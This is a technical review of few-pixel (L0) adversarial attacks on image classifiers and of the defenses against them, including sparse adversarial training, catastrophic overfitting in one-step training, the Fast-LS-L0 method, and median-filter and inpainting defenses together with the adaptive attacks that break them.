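Restarting less often makes sense with so few iterations, because each restart discards the progress of the search. The benefit of mixing gradient types is more surprising. One plausible reason is that each type tends to steer the attack towards certain pixels, and a network trained with only one type overfits to attacks on those pixels.

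The best training budget is 120 pixels, which is six times the test budget of k = 20 and nearly 12% of the image. Zhong and colleagues found that with a larger training budget, the pixels the training attack changes overlap more with those sAA picks at k = 20. Some of that overlap arises simply because 120 pixels cover more of the image than 20, but it is still useful if the main weakness of a short attack is that it picks the wrong pixels.

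The attack also stops perturbing an image once the network misclassifies it. Zhong and colleagues showed that this early stopping is essential to plain adversarial training with sPGD. Without it, a network trained at a budget of 40 pixels suffered catastrophic overfitting despite the 20 attack steps, and training at 120 pixels diverged. They attribute the benefit to smaller weight gradients, since the gradients grow very large when the attack continues after succeeding.

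Zhong and Liu used the attack in two training methods. sAT is plain adversarial training, which minimizes the usual cross-entropy loss on the attacked images. sTRADES builds on TRADES, an earlier method that combines two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sTRADES}}=\mathrm{CE}\bigl(f(x),y\bigr)+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(f(x),f(\tilde x)\bigr)$$

The cross-entropy term CE rewards correct classification of the clean image x. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL measures how much the output probabilities for the attacked image x̃ differ from those for x, and the weight γ balances the two terms. sTRADES therefore trains on both clean and attacked images, whereas sAT trains only on attacked images.

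### Results at 20 pixels

Zhong and Liu used the full CIFAR-10 test set to compare networks trained in different ways. The sPGD column gives the lower result from the attack's two versions.

| Training | Networks | Clean | sPGD | Sparse-RS | sAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 93.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞, budget 8/255 | 4 | 84.6–92.4% | 9.0–9.9% | 6.1–8.5% | 5.3–6.7% |
| L2, budget 0.5 | 4 | 89.8–95.2% | 5.8–15.8% | 10.5–18.8% | 4.9–14.1% |
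| L1, budget 12 | 2 | 76.2–80.7% | 17.9–18.1% | 24.6–25.0% | 16.8–16.9% |
| PGD₀, plain | 1 | 77.5% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| PGD₀ with TRADES | 1 | 90.0% | 27.3% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| sAT | 1 | 84.5% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| sTRADES | 1 | 89.8% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

sTRADES has by far the highest robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy is only about four points below that of the standard network. It beats sAT on both measures.

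Part of sTRADES's lead over PGD₀ training comes from its larger training budget, since the PGD₀ networks used the original settings. But sTRADES still reached 34.0% when trained at 20 pixels, against 4.5% for PGD₀ with TRADES, so the better attack accounts for much of the difference. The 61.7% is probably slightly too high, because Zhong and Liu appear to have chosen the training settings using the same test that produced it.

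sAT is also less stable to train, as Zhong and Liu note, and its results at other budgets look erratic. A network that they trained for 15 pixels kept 37.6% under sAA at that budget. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, the sAT network trained for 20 pixels kept 47.2% at 15 pixels on a smaller set of images. Its larger training budget may explain some of this gap.

The ranking was similar on other datasets. Each cell below gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under sAA. The sTRADES result on ImageNet-100 comes from Zhong and colleagues, and the other results come from Zhong and Liu. For CIFAR-100, the PGD₀ column shows the better of two networks.

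| Dataset and budget | Standard | PGD₀ | sAT | sTRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, k = 10 | 74.3% / 0.1% | 70.7% / 10.2% | 67.0% / 41.6% | 70.9% / 50.2% |
| ImageNet-100, k = 200 | 83.0% / 0.0% | 76.0% / 1.8% | 86.2% / 61.2% | 84.8% / 75.8% |
| GTSRB at 224 × 224, k = 600 | 99.9% / 0.3% | 99.8% / 0.0% | 99.8% / 85.4% | – |

On ImageNet-100, both robust networks classified clean images slightly better than the standard one. The test used only 500 images, so the difference may be due to chance. Training is slow. On a single GPU, sAT took more than five hours on CIFAR-10 and 325 hours on ImageNet-100.

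### Fitting the training attack

The CIFAR-10 results for sAT show that accuracy under the training attack can overstate robustness. The network kept 75.3% accuracy under sPGD, the attack it trained on, even though the test ran 500 times as many iterations as training did. Sparse-RS, which uses no gradients, cut accuracy to 36.2%. The full ensemble did no better than Sparse-RS alone, so sPGD added nothing measurable. For sTRADES, the gap between sPGD and Sparse-RS is smaller but still 20 points.

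This is gradient masking, in which a network's gradients mislead the attacker although adversarial inputs exist. Zhong and Liu attribute it to the non-convexity of the L0 set, because projecting onto that set often pushes updates away from the gradient's direction. That can't be the whole explanation, because the set is the same for every network in the table, and sPGD beat Sparse-RS on all the L1- and L2-trained ones. Training on sPGD seems to have made the gradients themselves misleading. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that on the sAT and sTRADES networks, the gradient ranks candidate pixels in roughly the reverse of their true order of usefulness. It did not find this reversal on any of nine robust networks trained in other ways.

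As with the L1 attacks on MNIST, a low training loss can mean that the network resists changed pixels, or only that its gradients direct the attack towards harmless pixels. Both seem to have happened with sAT. Some of its robustness carries over to Sparse-RS, an attack not used in training, under which the sAT network is more accurate than every network trained on L1, L2 or L∞ perturbations. But its accuracy under Sparse-RS is about half its accuracy under sPGD.

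A later result suggests that tuning a method by its accuracy under the training attack, sPGD, can even lead to rejecting changes that improve robustness to sAA. Zhong and colleagues replaced the fixed labels in sAT with soft labels, which are running averages of the network's predictions. Accuracy rose from 36.2% to 55.5% under sAA but fell from 75.3% to 74.0% under sPGD. Adding soft labels and noise to sTRADES raised its accuracy from 61.7% to 65.5% under sAA but lowered it from 81.7% to 72.2% under sPGD.

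On traffic signs, the gap between sAT's robust accuracy under sPGD and under Sparse-RS depends on image size. For 32 × 32 images and k = 12, Zhong and colleagues measured 96.0% under sPGD and 43.2% under Sparse-RS. For the 224 × 224 version and k = 600, Zhong and Liu measured 88.6% under sPGD and 88.4% under Sparse-RS. The gap may have closed because Sparse-RS, a random search, is weaker when it has far more pixels to search, so these results don't show that training on large images avoids the problem. Even on the standard network, Sparse-RS failed on 18.0% of the large images, against 0.3% for sPGD.

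### Patches within the same budget

Zhong and Liu also extended sPGD to attacks that change patches of neighboring pixels. They present the results as evidence that adversarial training protects poorly against unfamiliar kinds of perturbation. However, an attack with two 3 × 3 patches changes at most 18 pixels, so it is also a valid 20-pixel attack. The sTRADES network on CIFAR-10 kept 46.7% accuracy under this two-patch attack. Its true robust accuracy at k = 20 is therefore at most 46.7%, 15 points below the 61.7% measured with sAA.

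The discrepancy is much larger on ImageNet-100. Two 10 × 10 patches cover at most 200 pixels, the same budget as in the table above. They reduced the sAT network's accuracy to 10.0%, compared with 61.2% under sAA without the patch restriction. The standard network's accuracy under the same patches was 4.0%, so most of sAT's apparent advantage on this dataset disappeared. This is probably because a block of neighboring pixels can resemble a small piece of an object, and a search that picks pixels individually will rarely find such a block.

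Training directly on patches raised accuracy against them to 72.3% on CIFAR-10 and 35.8% on ImageNet-100. Zhong and Liu did not run the patch attacks on the L1-, L2- or L∞-trained networks, so it is unknown whether sTRADES would keep its large lead over those networks against patches.

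## Fast few-pixel training and its collapse

Most of the time in adversarial training against few-pixel attacks is spent on the attack, which takes 20 steps for every batch of images. A one-step attack would cut training on CIFAR-10 from more than five hours to less than one. Zhong, Huang and Liu made that change in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l0 Bounded Perturbations*. Accuracy under sAA at k = 20 fell from 36.2% to 0% for sAT (plain adversarial training) and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES, which also trains on clean images.

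The sAT result is catastrophic overfitting, which occurred at training budgets of 20, 40 and 120 pixels. Starting the attack from random noise did not prevent it, although random starts help in other norms.

The collapse in few-pixel training also looks different from the one known from dense perturbations. *SORA* (2026) describes the dense case as a loss of robustness to multi-step attacks within a few epochs, with no drop in clean accuracy. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved an L∞-trained network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

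Under a pixel budget, Zhong and colleagues saw wide swings in clean accuracy throughout training instead of that sudden switch. The swings continued even in the last phase, when a low learning rate keeps each update small. The team took this as a sign that tiny changes to the weights can change the loss abruptly.

### The attack picks the wrong pixels

Earlier work on dense perturbations traced the collapse to steps of the wrong size. The network learns to resist the full step but not a shorter one in the same direction. Zhong and colleagues checked whether this also happens under L0 by applying only part of each one-step perturbation. They used 20-pixel perturbations to test each of three networks trained with one-step sAT. The table gives accuracy by the share of the perturbation applied, with accuracy under sAA in the last column.

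| Training budget | 0% (clean) | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | sAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 77.5% | 69.1% | 80.4% | 88.0% | 90.2% | 90.4% | 0.0% |
| 40 pixels | 70.2% | 64.3% | 79.8% | 87.4% | 89.6% | 89.6% | 0.0% |
| 120 pixels | 32.5% | 24.5% | 41.5% | 65.2% | 72.8% | 67.6% | 0.0% |

Scaling the perturbation down to a fifth of its size lowers accuracy by six to eight points compared with clean images, so the dense-norm pattern appears faintly. But no fraction of the perturbation brings accuracy close to the zero reached under sAA.

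All three networks classify fully attacked images more accurately than clean ones. This is probably because the attack uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the altered pixels can reveal that label. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) similarly argues that, with dense perturbations, one-step attacks explore too few directions and the network learns to treat their perturbations as a trigger.

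The problem may be the choice of pixels rather than the size of the change. Zhong and colleagues compared the pixels that one-step sPGD changes with those that sAA changes, and found almost no overlap. The distances between the two sets were about 1.75 to 2, where 2 means no pixels in common. But they made this comparison on networks from 20-step training, so it is better evidence of the attack's weakness than of what happens in the collapsed networks.

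The interpolation test also has a gap, because it scales each color change up and down without testing a different color at the same pixel. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that on the 20-step sAT and sTRADES networks, the gradient is misleading about which pixel to change and no better than chance as a guide to the new pixel's color. The one-step attack may therefore use both the wrong pixel and the wrong color.

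The diagnosis that the attack picks the wrong pixels explains why remedies developed for dense norms fail. Most add noise, adjust the step length or make the loss closer to linear around each image, and none of this helps the attack find better pixels. Zhong and colleagues tuned eight such methods for CIFAR-10 and tested them with sAA at k = 20.

| Method | What it does | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
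| ATTA | reuses perturbations from earlier epochs | 0.0% |
| GradAlign | aligns the gradients at clean and perturbed images | 0.0% |
| FLC Pool | filters out high frequencies inside the network | 0.0% |
| N-LAP | perturbs the weights layer by layer | 0.0% |
| N-AAER | penalizes abnormal adversarial examples | 0.1% |
| Free-AT | uses each gradient for both the attack and the weights | 8.9% |
| Fast-BAT | treats attack and training as two linked optimization problems | 14.1% |
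| NuAT | penalizes differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images | 51.9% |

NuAT is the exception. It doesn't improve the choice of pixels either, but its penalty makes the network's output smoother.

A larger training budget makes the attack's pixels overlap more with sAA's, but it also makes training with a one-step attack less stable. The network trained with a 120-pixel budget classified only 32.5% of clean images correctly.

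### Why the loss can jump

Zhong and colleagues argue that a pixel budget makes the training loss itself rougher. Take two nearby settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂, and let δ₁ and δ₂ be the worst allowed perturbations of the same image for each. If the network's outputs are smooth in the weights and the input, then

$$\|G(\theta_1)-G(\theta_2)\|\;\le\;4L_\theta\;+\;L_{\theta x}\,\|\delta_1-\delta_2\|\;+\;L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|$$

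Here G(θ) is the training gradient, which gives the effect of each weight on the loss under the worst perturbation. The constant L_θ bounds how fast the outputs change with the weights. L_θθ and L_θx bound how fast the outputs' gradient changes with the weights and the input, respectively.

The last term vanishes as the two settings approach each other, but the term with ‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ may not. Suppose k = 1 and two pixels are almost equally good targets. A tiny weight update can make the second pixel the better target. The worst perturbation then jumps to that pixel, so the next training gradient is computed on a quite different input.

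The distance the perturbation can jump depends on the budget. The table shows the largest possible distance between two allowed perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image, first as a sum of absolute differences and then as Euclidean distance.

| Training budget | Sum of differences | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| L0, 120 pixels | 720 | 26.8 |
| L∞, 8/255 | 193 | 3.5 |
| L2, 0.5 | 55 | 1.0 |
| L1, 24 | 48 | 6.9 |
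| L0, 1 pixel | 6 | 2.4 |

Zhong and colleagues report smaller sums for L1 and L2 (24 and 1), but their own formula gives 48 for L1, and their L2 formula leaves out perturbations that spread over the whole image. Correcting both values reverses the order of L1 and L2, but the usual 120-pixel budget still allows by far the largest jump.

The bound limits how rough the loss can be but doesn't prove that it is that rough. It is also loose, since the same proof method gives a leftover term of 2L_θ for training on clean images, where the gradient doesn't jump at all under these assumptions.

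### Measuring the roughness

Zhong and colleagues measured roughness directly by estimating the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights. A large eigenvalue means the loss curves sharply in some direction. The eigenvalues grew with the pixel budget, and even at a budget of one pixel they were larger than for networks trained under L1, L2 or L∞.

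They also plotted the loss while moving the weights a short way along the two most curved directions. For the one-pixel network, the loss climbed to around 60. For the L1 network, it stayed between roughly 1.4 and 2.2, and it varied even less for the L2 and L∞ networks.

The theory doesn't explain the one-pixel result, the most striking of these measurements. A single pixel allows a smaller jump than the L1 or L∞ budget, measured by either distance in the table, so something other than the size of the jump must make this network's loss so rough.

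One possible explanation is that collapse causes the roughness rather than results from it. Zhong and colleagues note that only the L0 networks in this comparison collapsed. The L1 and L∞ networks were trained with Fast-EG-L1 and GradAlign, which are designed to prevent collapse, so the comparison is between networks that collapsed and networks that did not.

The same problem affects a test in which Zhong and colleagues measured how much the gradients used to update the weights differ between a one-step and a multi-step attack. The average distance was 15.8 for the one-pixel network and less than 0.001 for the other three. A collapsed network resists only the weaker attack, so its gradients should differ greatly between the two attacks whatever the shape of the loss.

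### Fast-LS-L0

Their remedy, Fast-LS-L0 (LS for loss smoothing), keeps the one-step attack and changes the loss in two ways.

Soft labels address first-order smoothness, which is how fast the loss itself can change. A hard label gives the correct class a weight of 1 and every other class 0, while a soft label spreads the weight over several classes. The rate at which the loss can change is at most

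$$A_\theta=2L_\theta\sum_{i\in S_+}y_i$$

where yᵢ is the label's weight on class i, and S₊ contains the classes whose predicted probability rises between the two weight settings. With a hard label, the sum can be 1. With a soft label it is always less than 1, because probabilities add up to 1 and cannot all rise together.

A mix of clean and adversarial loss addresses second-order smoothness, which is how fast the gradient can change:

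$$\mathcal{L}_{\epsilon,\alpha}(x,\theta)=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(x,\theta)+\alpha\max_{\delta}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\theta)$$

The clean part of the loss doesn't depend on any perturbation, so the term with ‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ is multiplied by α. With α = 0.75, the value Zhong and colleagues use for this simple mixture, the term shrinks by a quarter. The sTRADES loss both includes a clean term and uses the network's output on the clean image as a soft label for the attacked one.

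On CIFAR-10, one training step of Fast-LS-L0 works as follows:

1. Add random noise to between 0 and 240 pixels, up to twice the training budget. This is the noise from N-FGSM, and it exposes the network to changes at pixels that the attack would miss.
2. Run one step of sPGD from the noisy image with a budget of 120 pixels.
3. From epoch 50 of 100 onwards, update the image's soft label to 90% of its old value plus 10% of the network's current prediction. This is self-adaptive training, which also gives images with less certain labels less weight.
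4. Update the weights on the sTRADES loss, using the noisy image as the clean one and the soft label as its target.

The ablation gives accuracy under sAA at k = 20 for models all trained with one-step attacks. The last two columns differ in whether the training attack maximizes the usual cross-entropy or the divergence between the outputs for the clean and attacked images.

| | sAT | Simple mixture | sTRADES, cross-entropy attack | sTRADES, divergence attack |
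|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.0% | 2.6% | 31.0% | 55.4% |
| With noise | 0.3% | 17.5% | 46.9% | 55.9% |
| With soft labels | 29.3% | 30.3% | 61.4% | 59.4% |
| With both | 43.8% | 39.2% | **63.0%** | 62.6% |

Soft labels help most, raising sAT from zero to 29.3%, whereas noise alone barely improves it. The simple mixture still collapses on its own, and adds only one point over sAT when both use soft labels. When both use soft labels and noise, the mixture does worse than sAT. The sTRADES loss is much more effective than the mixture, which suggests that its penalty on differing outputs matters more than the clean term.

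### Accuracy and training time

Fast-LS-L0 reached 63.0% on CIFAR-10 in about 50 minutes. With the same soft labels and noise, 20-step sTRADES took nearly five and a half hours to reach 65.5%. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, accuracy under sAA and training time.

| Dataset and budget | Fast-LS-L0 | 20-step sTRADES | 20-step sTRADES with soft labels and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, k = 20 | 82.5% / 63.0%, 0.8 h | 89.8% / 61.7%, 5.5 h | 82.2% / 65.5%, 5.4 h |
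| CIFAR-100, k = 10 | 65.3% / 52.2%, 1.1 h | 70.9% / 50.2%, 5.2 h | 63.8% / 55.3%, 5.7 h |
| ImageNet-100, k = 200 | 82.4% / 72.4%, 44 h | 84.8% / 75.8%, 359 h | 82.4% / 77.8%, 360 h |
| GTSRB at 32 × 32, k = 12 | 97.8% / 63.2%, 0.1 h | 97.8% / 67.4%, 1.1 h | 95.6% / 75.2%, 1.1 h |

On the two CIFAR datasets, the one-step method is slightly more robust than the original 20-step sTRADES, but its clean accuracy is six to seven points lower. On ImageNet-100, it takes about an eighth of the time and scores 5.4 points below the best 20-step network. The gap is largest on traffic signs, at 12 points. Using the divergence attack on that dataset raises the one-step result to 67.8%.

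The gradients of the one-step network also seem less misleading. On CIFAR-10, sPGD left 67.2% of images correctly classified and Sparse-RS 65.4%, a gap of about two points, compared with 20 for the original sTRADES. But on traffic signs, the best single attack left 74.4% and the ensemble 63.2%, so different attacks broke different images, and an additional attack might well break more. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduced an attack that lowered the robust accuracy of sTRADES, but did not test Fast-LS-L0.

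Fast-LS-L0 also works on other architectures. One-step sAT left ConvNeXt and Swin Transformer, two newer designs, with less than 1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while Fast-LS-L0 gave them 78.6% and 58.9%. The ConvNeXt result is well above that of any network in the table trained with 20-step attacks, so architecture may matter more than the number of attack steps.

### Does a rough loss cause the collapse?

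Changing the loss restores robustness even when the attack stays weak, which is the best evidence that the loss contributes to the collapse. With soft labels, noise and the sTRADES loss, robust accuracy was 61.4% with a training budget of 20 pixels and 63.0% with 120, although the smaller budget's attack overlaps less with sAA. A better attack isn't enough to prevent collapse either, since sAT without early stopping collapsed even with 20 steps. The attack choosing the wrong pixels therefore can't be the whole cause.

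But the measured roughness doesn't track robustness well. The two versions of one-step sTRADES have nearly the same Hessian eigenvalues, although one is 24 points more robust. Adding soft labels to the less robust version nearly doubled its robustness and barely changed the eigenvalues. Soft labels did flatten the plotted loss, lowering its peak from around 40 to around 15, but by that measure the more robust sTRADES version is the rougher one.

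Ordinary label smoothing moves a fixed share of the label's weight to the other classes. This lowers the bound A_θ, as self-adaptive labels do, but Zhong and colleagues found that training with it still collapsed to 0%. Self-adaptive labels must therefore do more than soften the target, perhaps by softening it most on images where the network's prediction is uncertain. Averaging the network's weights over training, another way of smoothing, lowered Fast-LS-L0 from 63.0% to 59.1%. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to too much smoothing, but that explanation is hard to test without a measure of the right amount.

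Under L∞, collapse doesn't require a rough loss. Pan moved a network's weights in a straight line from their running average, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. Training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path, while robustness fell by 69% to 77%. The swings in clean accuracy suggest that something else happens under L0, so this result doesn't refute the rough-loss explanation there.

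Zhong and colleagues mostly describe roughness as aggravating the collapse and correlating with it, and the evidence supports that weaker claim. To show that roughness comes first, an experiment would have to measure curvature at short intervals during training, as Pan did with robustness, and find that curvature rises before robustness falls.

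## Median filters and other input cleaning, and how they were broken

Input cleaning alters each image just before classification to try to remove the attacker's changes. It leaves the network's weights unchanged, so it avoids the hours or days of training that adversarial training requires. It looks well suited to few-pixel attacks. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) compares their effect to salt-and-pepper noise, the stray black and white dots that a median filter removes well.

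### What a median filter stops

A 3 × 3 median filter replaces every pixel value with the median of the nine values in the square around it. Sort the nine clean values as v₁ ≤ v₂ ≤ … ≤ v₉, so that the output is v₅. Now suppose an attacker changes m of them. The most effective way to raise the output is to turn the m smallest values white. The fifth-smallest value is then v₅₊ₘ. The same argument holds for lowering the output, so for m up to 4

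$$v_{5-m}\ \le\ \text{output}\ \le\ v_{5+m}$$

Suppose the nine pixels in a patch of sky have the values 0.50, 0.51, and so on up to 0.58, so the median is 0.54. Changing one pixel can move the output no further than 0.53 or 0.55, however extreme the new color, and changing four can move it no further than 0.50 or 0.58. But if the attacker changes five pixels, a majority, to the same value, the output takes that value.

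In smooth regions, a 3×3 median filter almost cancels isolated changes, but it also spreads them because each pixel belongs to nine windows. Twenty isolated changes can shift up to 180 output pixels by one rank each, so the network receives a weaker but denser perturbation.

In a textured region, shifting the median by one rank can change its value a lot. For example, if a window on the edge of an object has four pixels at 0.1 and five at 0.9, the median is 0.9. If the attacker darkens one bright pixel to 0.1, the median falls to 0.1.

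The median filter is also weak against clusters of changed pixels. A solid 4 × 5 block uses up the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 20 pixels and holds a majority in every 3 × 3 window centered on one of its pixels, except at its four corners, so its color survives at 16 pixels of the filtered image. Away from the image border, 20 changes can control at most 36 outputs, because each output needs five changed pixels in its window and each changed pixel lies in nine windows. The border is weaker because the filter fills the missing part of a window with mirrored copies of the pixels there. In the version Xu and colleagues use, a pixel at the corner of the image counts four times in its own window, so an attacker can control the output there by changing that pixel and one neighbor.

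The filter also removes real detail. A line one pixel wide fills only three of the nine pixels in a 3×3 window, so the filter removes it just as it would remove an attacker's changes.

### Feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues call their method feature squeezing because it merges many slightly different images into one. Besides median filters, they tried reducing the number of brightness levels and averaging similar patches. They tested the method against two L0 attacks that aimed for a chosen wrong class and did not account for the filter. JSMA greedily changes the most influential pixels. CW-L0 starts with changes across the whole image and keeps freezing the pixels that matter least until the attack no longer works.

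The table gives accuracy after filtering. The ranges cover two choices of target class.

| Dataset | Median filter | Clean images | CW-L0 | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 99.4% | 0% | 27–40% |
| MNIST | 2 × 2 | 99.3% | 36–39% | 56–62% |
| MNIST | 3 × 3 | 99.0% | 59–67% | 79–82% |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 94.8% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 × 2 | 89.3% | 85–88% | 76–84% |
| ImageNet | none | 69.7% | 0% | – |
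| ImageNet | 2 × 2 | 65.4% | 85% | – |
| ImageNet | 3 × 3 | 62.1% | 79–81% | – |

The attack columns use 100 images that the network classified correctly before the attack, so they can't be compared with the clean column. On CIFAR-10, CW-L0 changed about 2% of the pixels, close to the usual budget, and JSMA changed 8% to 10%. Reducing the brightness levels to 16 per channel helped much less, because rounding reverses only small changes. With 16 levels, the CIFAR-10 network classified at most 10% of the CW-L0 images correctly, and the ImageNet network 38% or 67%, depending on the target class.

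On ImageNet, the 2 × 2 filter did better than the 3 × 3 one, although its worst case is worse. The 2 × 2 filter outputs the third-smallest of four values, so two white pixels are enough to turn the output white, but these attacks evidently didn't exploit that.

Xu and colleagues don't recommend a filter on its own. They use it to build a detector, which compares the network's class probabilities g before and after filtering:

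$$\text{score}(x)=\|g(x)-g(x_{\text{filtered}})\|_1$$

The score runs from 0, when the two predictions are identical, to 2, when each gives full confidence to a different class. The detector rejects an image whose score exceeds a threshold, set so that at most 5% of the clean images used for tuning exceed it. A joint version applies several squeezers and takes the highest score. On CIFAR-10 it caught 98% to 100% of successful CW-L0 images and 84% to 89% of JSMA images, and it rejected 4.9% of clean ones. The median filter alone caught the same shares, so the other squeezers did not improve detection of these L0 attacks.

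The CIFAR-10 threshold is high, at 1.14, because filtering disturbs the predictions on many clean images too. Suppose the network gives an attacked image a 78% probability of "dog" and 22% of "cat", and filtering reverses the two. The predicted label changes, but the score is only 1.12, so the detector accepts the image. An attack that keeps the network unsure can therefore evade the detector even when filtering changes the predicted label. JSMA images had an average confidence of only about 40%, which probably explains why the detector missed more of them.

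### Repairing only the suspicious pixels

A median filter can alter any part of the image, including parts the attacker never touched. Zuo, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples*, tried to repair only the pixels that looked wrong. An attack that changes as few pixels as possible tends to change each of them a lot, and in their tests about 90% of the changed pixels ended up with an extreme value. Their method has three steps:

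1. Flag every channel value below a limit α. Also flag every value above a limit β, unless both other channels of that pixel exceed 0.7. This exception protects bright areas such as sky.
2. Drop the flags in any connected region above a set size, because attacked pixels are mostly scattered.
3. Fill in the flagged values from their surroundings by inpainting, a standard technique for restoring damaged parts of a picture.

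On CIFAR-10, inpainting raised accuracy from zero to 87.3% on CW-L0 images and 96.1% on JSMA images, compared with 79.8% and 85.3% for a median filter. But the two inpainting results use different limits, each chosen from nine settings because it did best on the test images themselves. The setting that worked best for JSMA reached only 76.0% on CW-L0, less than the median filter. The best one for CW-L0 reached 88.8% on JSMA, so a defender who must choose one setting in advance could gain about 4 to 8 points over the median filter by using it. With inpainting, the network still correctly classified 95.6% of the clean images it had previously got right.

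The flagging rule never flags a pure white pixel, since all three channels exceed 0.7, or a value between α and β. It also misses changed pixels in a large enough cluster. Zuo and colleagues tried to steer the attack away from extreme values, but got the share of extreme values below 80% on only 5% of images. However, their attack was also minimizing the number of changed pixels. An attacker who is allowed to change a fixed 20 pixels can use less extreme colors for all of them.

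*Thwarting Adversarial Examples* (Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas, 2018) works with an image's frequencies instead of its colors. A few large frequency components describe most of a typical image, and the algorithm can estimate them even after an attacker arbitrarily changes a limited number of pixels. On MNIST images attacked with CW-L0, Zuo and colleagues measured 72.8% accuracy for this method and 88.2% for inpainting. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) designed tailored attacks for several defenses, including this one.

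Some defenses target attacks that change only one pixel. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) lists a "patch selection denoiser" and a detector based on variational autoencoders, which are networks that learn to compress and rebuild images. One-pixel attacks are the easiest case for any local filter, because no window can contain more than one changed pixel.

More recent cleaning methods use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *DIFFender* (2023) uses one to locate an adversarial patch and restore the image beneath it, and reports good robustness even against adaptive attacks. A patch is one connected region, though, so this result doesn't carry over to attacks that change 20 scattered pixels.

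### Why so little cleaning is enough

In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) overwrite a random pixel, preferably outside the main object, with a random pixel from nearby. They repeat this 100 times without trying to find the pixels the attacker changed. They then smooth the image with wavelet denoising, which splits it into patterns of different sizes and weakens the faint ones.

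On ImageNet images that the network had classified correctly, JSMA lowered accuracy to 25.5%. The defense raised it to 91.5%, or to 97.0% with a majority vote over ten runs. Prakash and colleagues left out the one-pixel attack because it didn't scale well to large images.

The 100 replacements affect about 0.1% of the image, so they miss nearly all of the attacker's changes. Even without the smoothing, the replacements brought accuracy on JSMA images to 95.7%. JPEG compression and wavelet denoising, each on its own, reached 91.6% and 89.1%. If almost any mild disturbance restores the right label, the attacked images must lie very close to the boundary between two classes.

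*Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) similarly argues that a simple filter is so effective against the CW attacks partly because they change the input as little as possible. The recovery rates therefore partly measure how fragile these adversarial examples were. An attacker who expects a filter can push the input further past the decision boundary.

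### Attacking the cleaning step and the network together

An adaptive attack targets the whole pipeline, including any detector. Four techniques cover most kinds of cleaning:

- Differentiate through the filter. The median is always one of the values in the window, so its derivative is 1 for the pixel that supplies it and 0 for the other eight. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, wrote a median filter that their attack could differentiate, and treated it as the first layer of the network.
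- Approximate steps that have no useful derivative, such as rounding or swapping pixels. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real cleaning step t when it classifies the image, but substitutes a smooth function when it computes the gradient. Since a cleaned image looks much like the original, that function can often be the identity:

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(t(x)))\approx \nabla_z \mathcal{L}(f(z))\big|_{z=t(x)}$$

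- Average over randomness. If the defense makes random choices, the attack averages the gradient over many of them, so that its perturbation works for most.
- Include the detector in the objective. Against feature squeezing, He and colleagues ran two copies of the network, one on the image and one on its filtered version, and pushed both towards the wrong class. They kept a result only if its detection score was below the threshold.

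An attack's objective can matter more than averaging over a defense's randomness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* examines a detector that works much like feature squeezing but adds random noise instead of applying a filter. Its designers claimed that it detected 71.4% of dense attacks, and averaging over the noise had not been enough to defeat it. The paper's new attack made the network's output scores match those of an ordinary image from another class. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught at most 17% of the resulting images, or none when the attack also averaged over the noise.

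Gradients are less helpful for beating a median filter under a pixel budget. Only the median pixel has a nonzero derivative, and raising it stops helping once it passes the next value in rank. The gradient doesn't reveal that changing five neighbors together would set the window's median. Gradient-free attacks such as Sparse-RS avoid this problem and can treat the filter as part of the network. Such attacks can succeed with few queries. In *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), one called BruSLeAttack fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 network on 99% of images by changing 10 pixels, with an average of 98 queries per success.

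### What the adaptive attacks achieved

He et al. succeeded on every image they attacked, both against the median filter alone and against the joint detector. They measured perturbation size by L2 distance.

| Defense | MNIST, mean L2 | CIFAR-10, mean L2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Median filter (3 × 3 on MNIST, 2 × 2 on CIFAR-10) | 1.29 | 0.205 |
| Joint feature-squeezing detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

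The median filter didn't force the attacker to make larger changes. On CIFAR-10, the images that evaded the joint detector even had a lower average score than clean images, 0.168 compared with 0.225.

But these perturbations were dense. Changing a single pixel to the color farthest from its own gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of at least 0.87, more than four times the average norm of the perturbations that beat the filter on CIFAR-10. A median filter can't be expected to stop a dense attack, because if all nine values in a window rise by 0.01, so does their median. The result rules out the filter as a general defense but doesn't measure how well it works when the attacker can change only a limited number of pixels.

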